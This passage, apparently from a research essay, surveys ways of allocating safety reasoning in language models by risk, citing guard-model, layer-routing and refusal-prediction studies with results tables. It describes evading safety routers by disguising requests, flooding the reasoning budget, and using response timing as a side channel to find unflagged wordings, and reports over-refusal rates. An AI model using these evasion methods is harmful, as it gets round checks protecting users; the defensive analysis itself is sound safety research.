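Matching the reasoning to the level added little by itself but helped when combined with the other reward. At the end of training, the judge still rated 76% of this model's safety reasoning as too shallow for the prompt. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning to reason about safety at all and from being rewarded for the right decision. Compliance with harmless prompts that sound dangerous fell from 97.6% to 91.2%.

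RAPO's levels measure how hard a danger is to recognize, regardless of its severity, so a plain request for a bomb recipe is at the lowest level and gets brief reasoning. In terms of the priority rule, the levels are a rough guide to marginal gain but don't include the consequence weight. He and colleagues' router uses the consequence weight without considering marginal gain.

In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to decide when reasoning is worthwhile. The guard checks a text against a list of policies, predicts which policies will be difficult to judge, and reasons only about those. During training, the researchers measured the marginal gain from reasoning directly by comparing the guard's verdict after reasoning with one made without it. The guard earned 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a mistake and lost 1.25 if it turned a correct verdict into a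 wrong one. The penalty was also larger for skipping reasoning on a hard case than for doing reasoning the guard had predicted to be unnecessary.

| Mode | Average F1 | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reasons | 89.3 | 116 | 2.64 |
| Reasons where it predicts difficulty | 90.3 | 669 | 7.45 |
| Always reasons | 89.7 | 1,069 | 11.55 |

The adaptive mode was about a third faster than constant reasoning and slightly more accurate. Compared with no reasoning, it took nearly three times as long and scored only one point higher. Whether that gain justifies the extra 4.8 seconds depends on how harmful a mistake would be, which the guard doesn't account for.

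Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, ration computation inside the model instead. For every token, a small router decides which of the layers of Llama-3-8B to run. Choosing one depth for each request had brought little benefit in looped models, but this router makes much finer choices, and Li and Harris trained it by changing individual decisions and checking whether the whole answer became safe. These are the results on WildJailbreak, with FlexiDepth, an earlier layer-skipping method, for comparison:

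| Version of Llama-3-8B | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| FlexiDepth | 41.7% | 5.5% |
| SafeDepth | 30.2% | 8.6% |

SafeDepth used 24.5% less computation than FlexiDepth and gave fewer unsafe responses, but more than three times as many as the full model. If every safe response to a harmful request counts as a refusal, the refusal gap is 70 points for the full model, 53 for FlexiDepth and 61 for SafeDepth, so the safety training recovered about half of the gap that FlexiDepth lost. Li and Harris found that restoring a single skipped layer sometimes made responses less safe. Restoring computation helped more consistently while the model processed the prompt than while it generated the answer.

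### Objections to allocating by risk

A router has to judge a query's risk before the reasoning that might reveal it. At low effort, for example, GPT-OSS-20B failed to recognise 73% of the harmful aims hidden in long prompts, and a quick check could well miss the same ones. LeanGuard is some evidence against this, since the small classifier matched much larger reasoning guards in a single pass. But Na acknowledges that current tests may be too easy for reasoning to help, in which case we can infer little from LeanGuard's success about the requests that need reasoning most.

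Models' predictions of their own refusals have a similar limit. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse each of 300 requests, then gave them the same requests in a fresh conversation. The predictions were 80–96% accurate overall, but only 56–79% accurate for requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Claude Sonnet 4.5's most confident predictions covered 85% of requests and were 98.3% accurate, so a company could perhaps have the model answer those requests quickly and reserve longer reasoning for the rest. This wouldn't work with every model, since GPT-5.2 made 80% of its wrong predictions with the highest confidence. A model can also correctly predict that it will comply with a request it should refuse.

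A better approach is for the company to let the model reason briefly and then decide from the result whether to continue, rather than decide everything at the start. In a study by He and colleagues, marginal gain couldn't be predicted from a bug report but became somewhat predictable after a failed first attempt (AUROC 0.65). The company can also give more reasoning to prompts that show signs of difficulty, such as a very long document or a request in code, even when they look innocent.

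**Users can disguise risk.** Someone who knows that dangerous-looking requests get more scrutiny will try to make theirs look harmless, and Elbakoury and colleagues list instructions aimed at the router itself among the dangers of routing. A company can limit the damage by giving every query some reasoning and distributing part of the budget at random. In the example with 80 upgrades, suppose the router flags ten dangerous queries and misses the other ten. If the company gives the remaining 70 upgrades to maths queries, it saves 71 units. If it distributes them at random among the 90 other queries, it can expect to save about 108, because most of the disguised queries also get an upgrade.

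An attacker could also use up the budget by flooding the service with queries that look dangerous. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a related system that asks the user a clarifying question when its risk detector raises an alarm, up to a fixed number of questions. It divides the remaining risk into dangers that the detector misses, dangers that the questions fail to resolve, and dangers that arise after the questions have run out. A separate reasoning allowance for each account would make the last kind harder to exploit.

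Users may also be able to infer from the length of the wait what the router flagged. GPT-OSS-20B's average reasoning would take about 0.8 seconds at low effort and 9.7 at high effort, a noticeable difference. An attacker could reword a request until the answer began quickly, then keep the wording that the router hadn't flagged. One slow answer reveals little, because hard maths questions also cause long waits, but comparing several versions of the same request would reveal more. The company could hide the difference by delaying every answer to match the slowest, but it would lose all the speed it had gained. Releasing answers only at fixed intervals, say every five seconds, would reveal less than leaving the waits unchanged and add less delay than matching the slowest answer.

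The most basic difficulty is that extra reasoning does not always improve decisions. In the worked example, a dangerous query should be upgraded before a maths query only if reasoning raises the chance of a correct decision by more than 0.6 percentage points. Models that refused about as many plain harmful requests after 100 tokens as after 16,000 would not meet even this low threshold. If longer reasoning made the model more likely to be fooled by a disguised harmful request, with a gain of −0.05, a router that ranked queries by consequence alone would still upgrade the 20 dangerous queries first, adding 50 units of loss.

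Companies can reduce this danger by measuring how much extra reasoning helps with each kind of request, even if they can't predict the gain for a single request. They could run the same prompts with and without extra reasoning, as Kazemi Rad and colleagues did during training, and count how many decisions improve and how many get worse.
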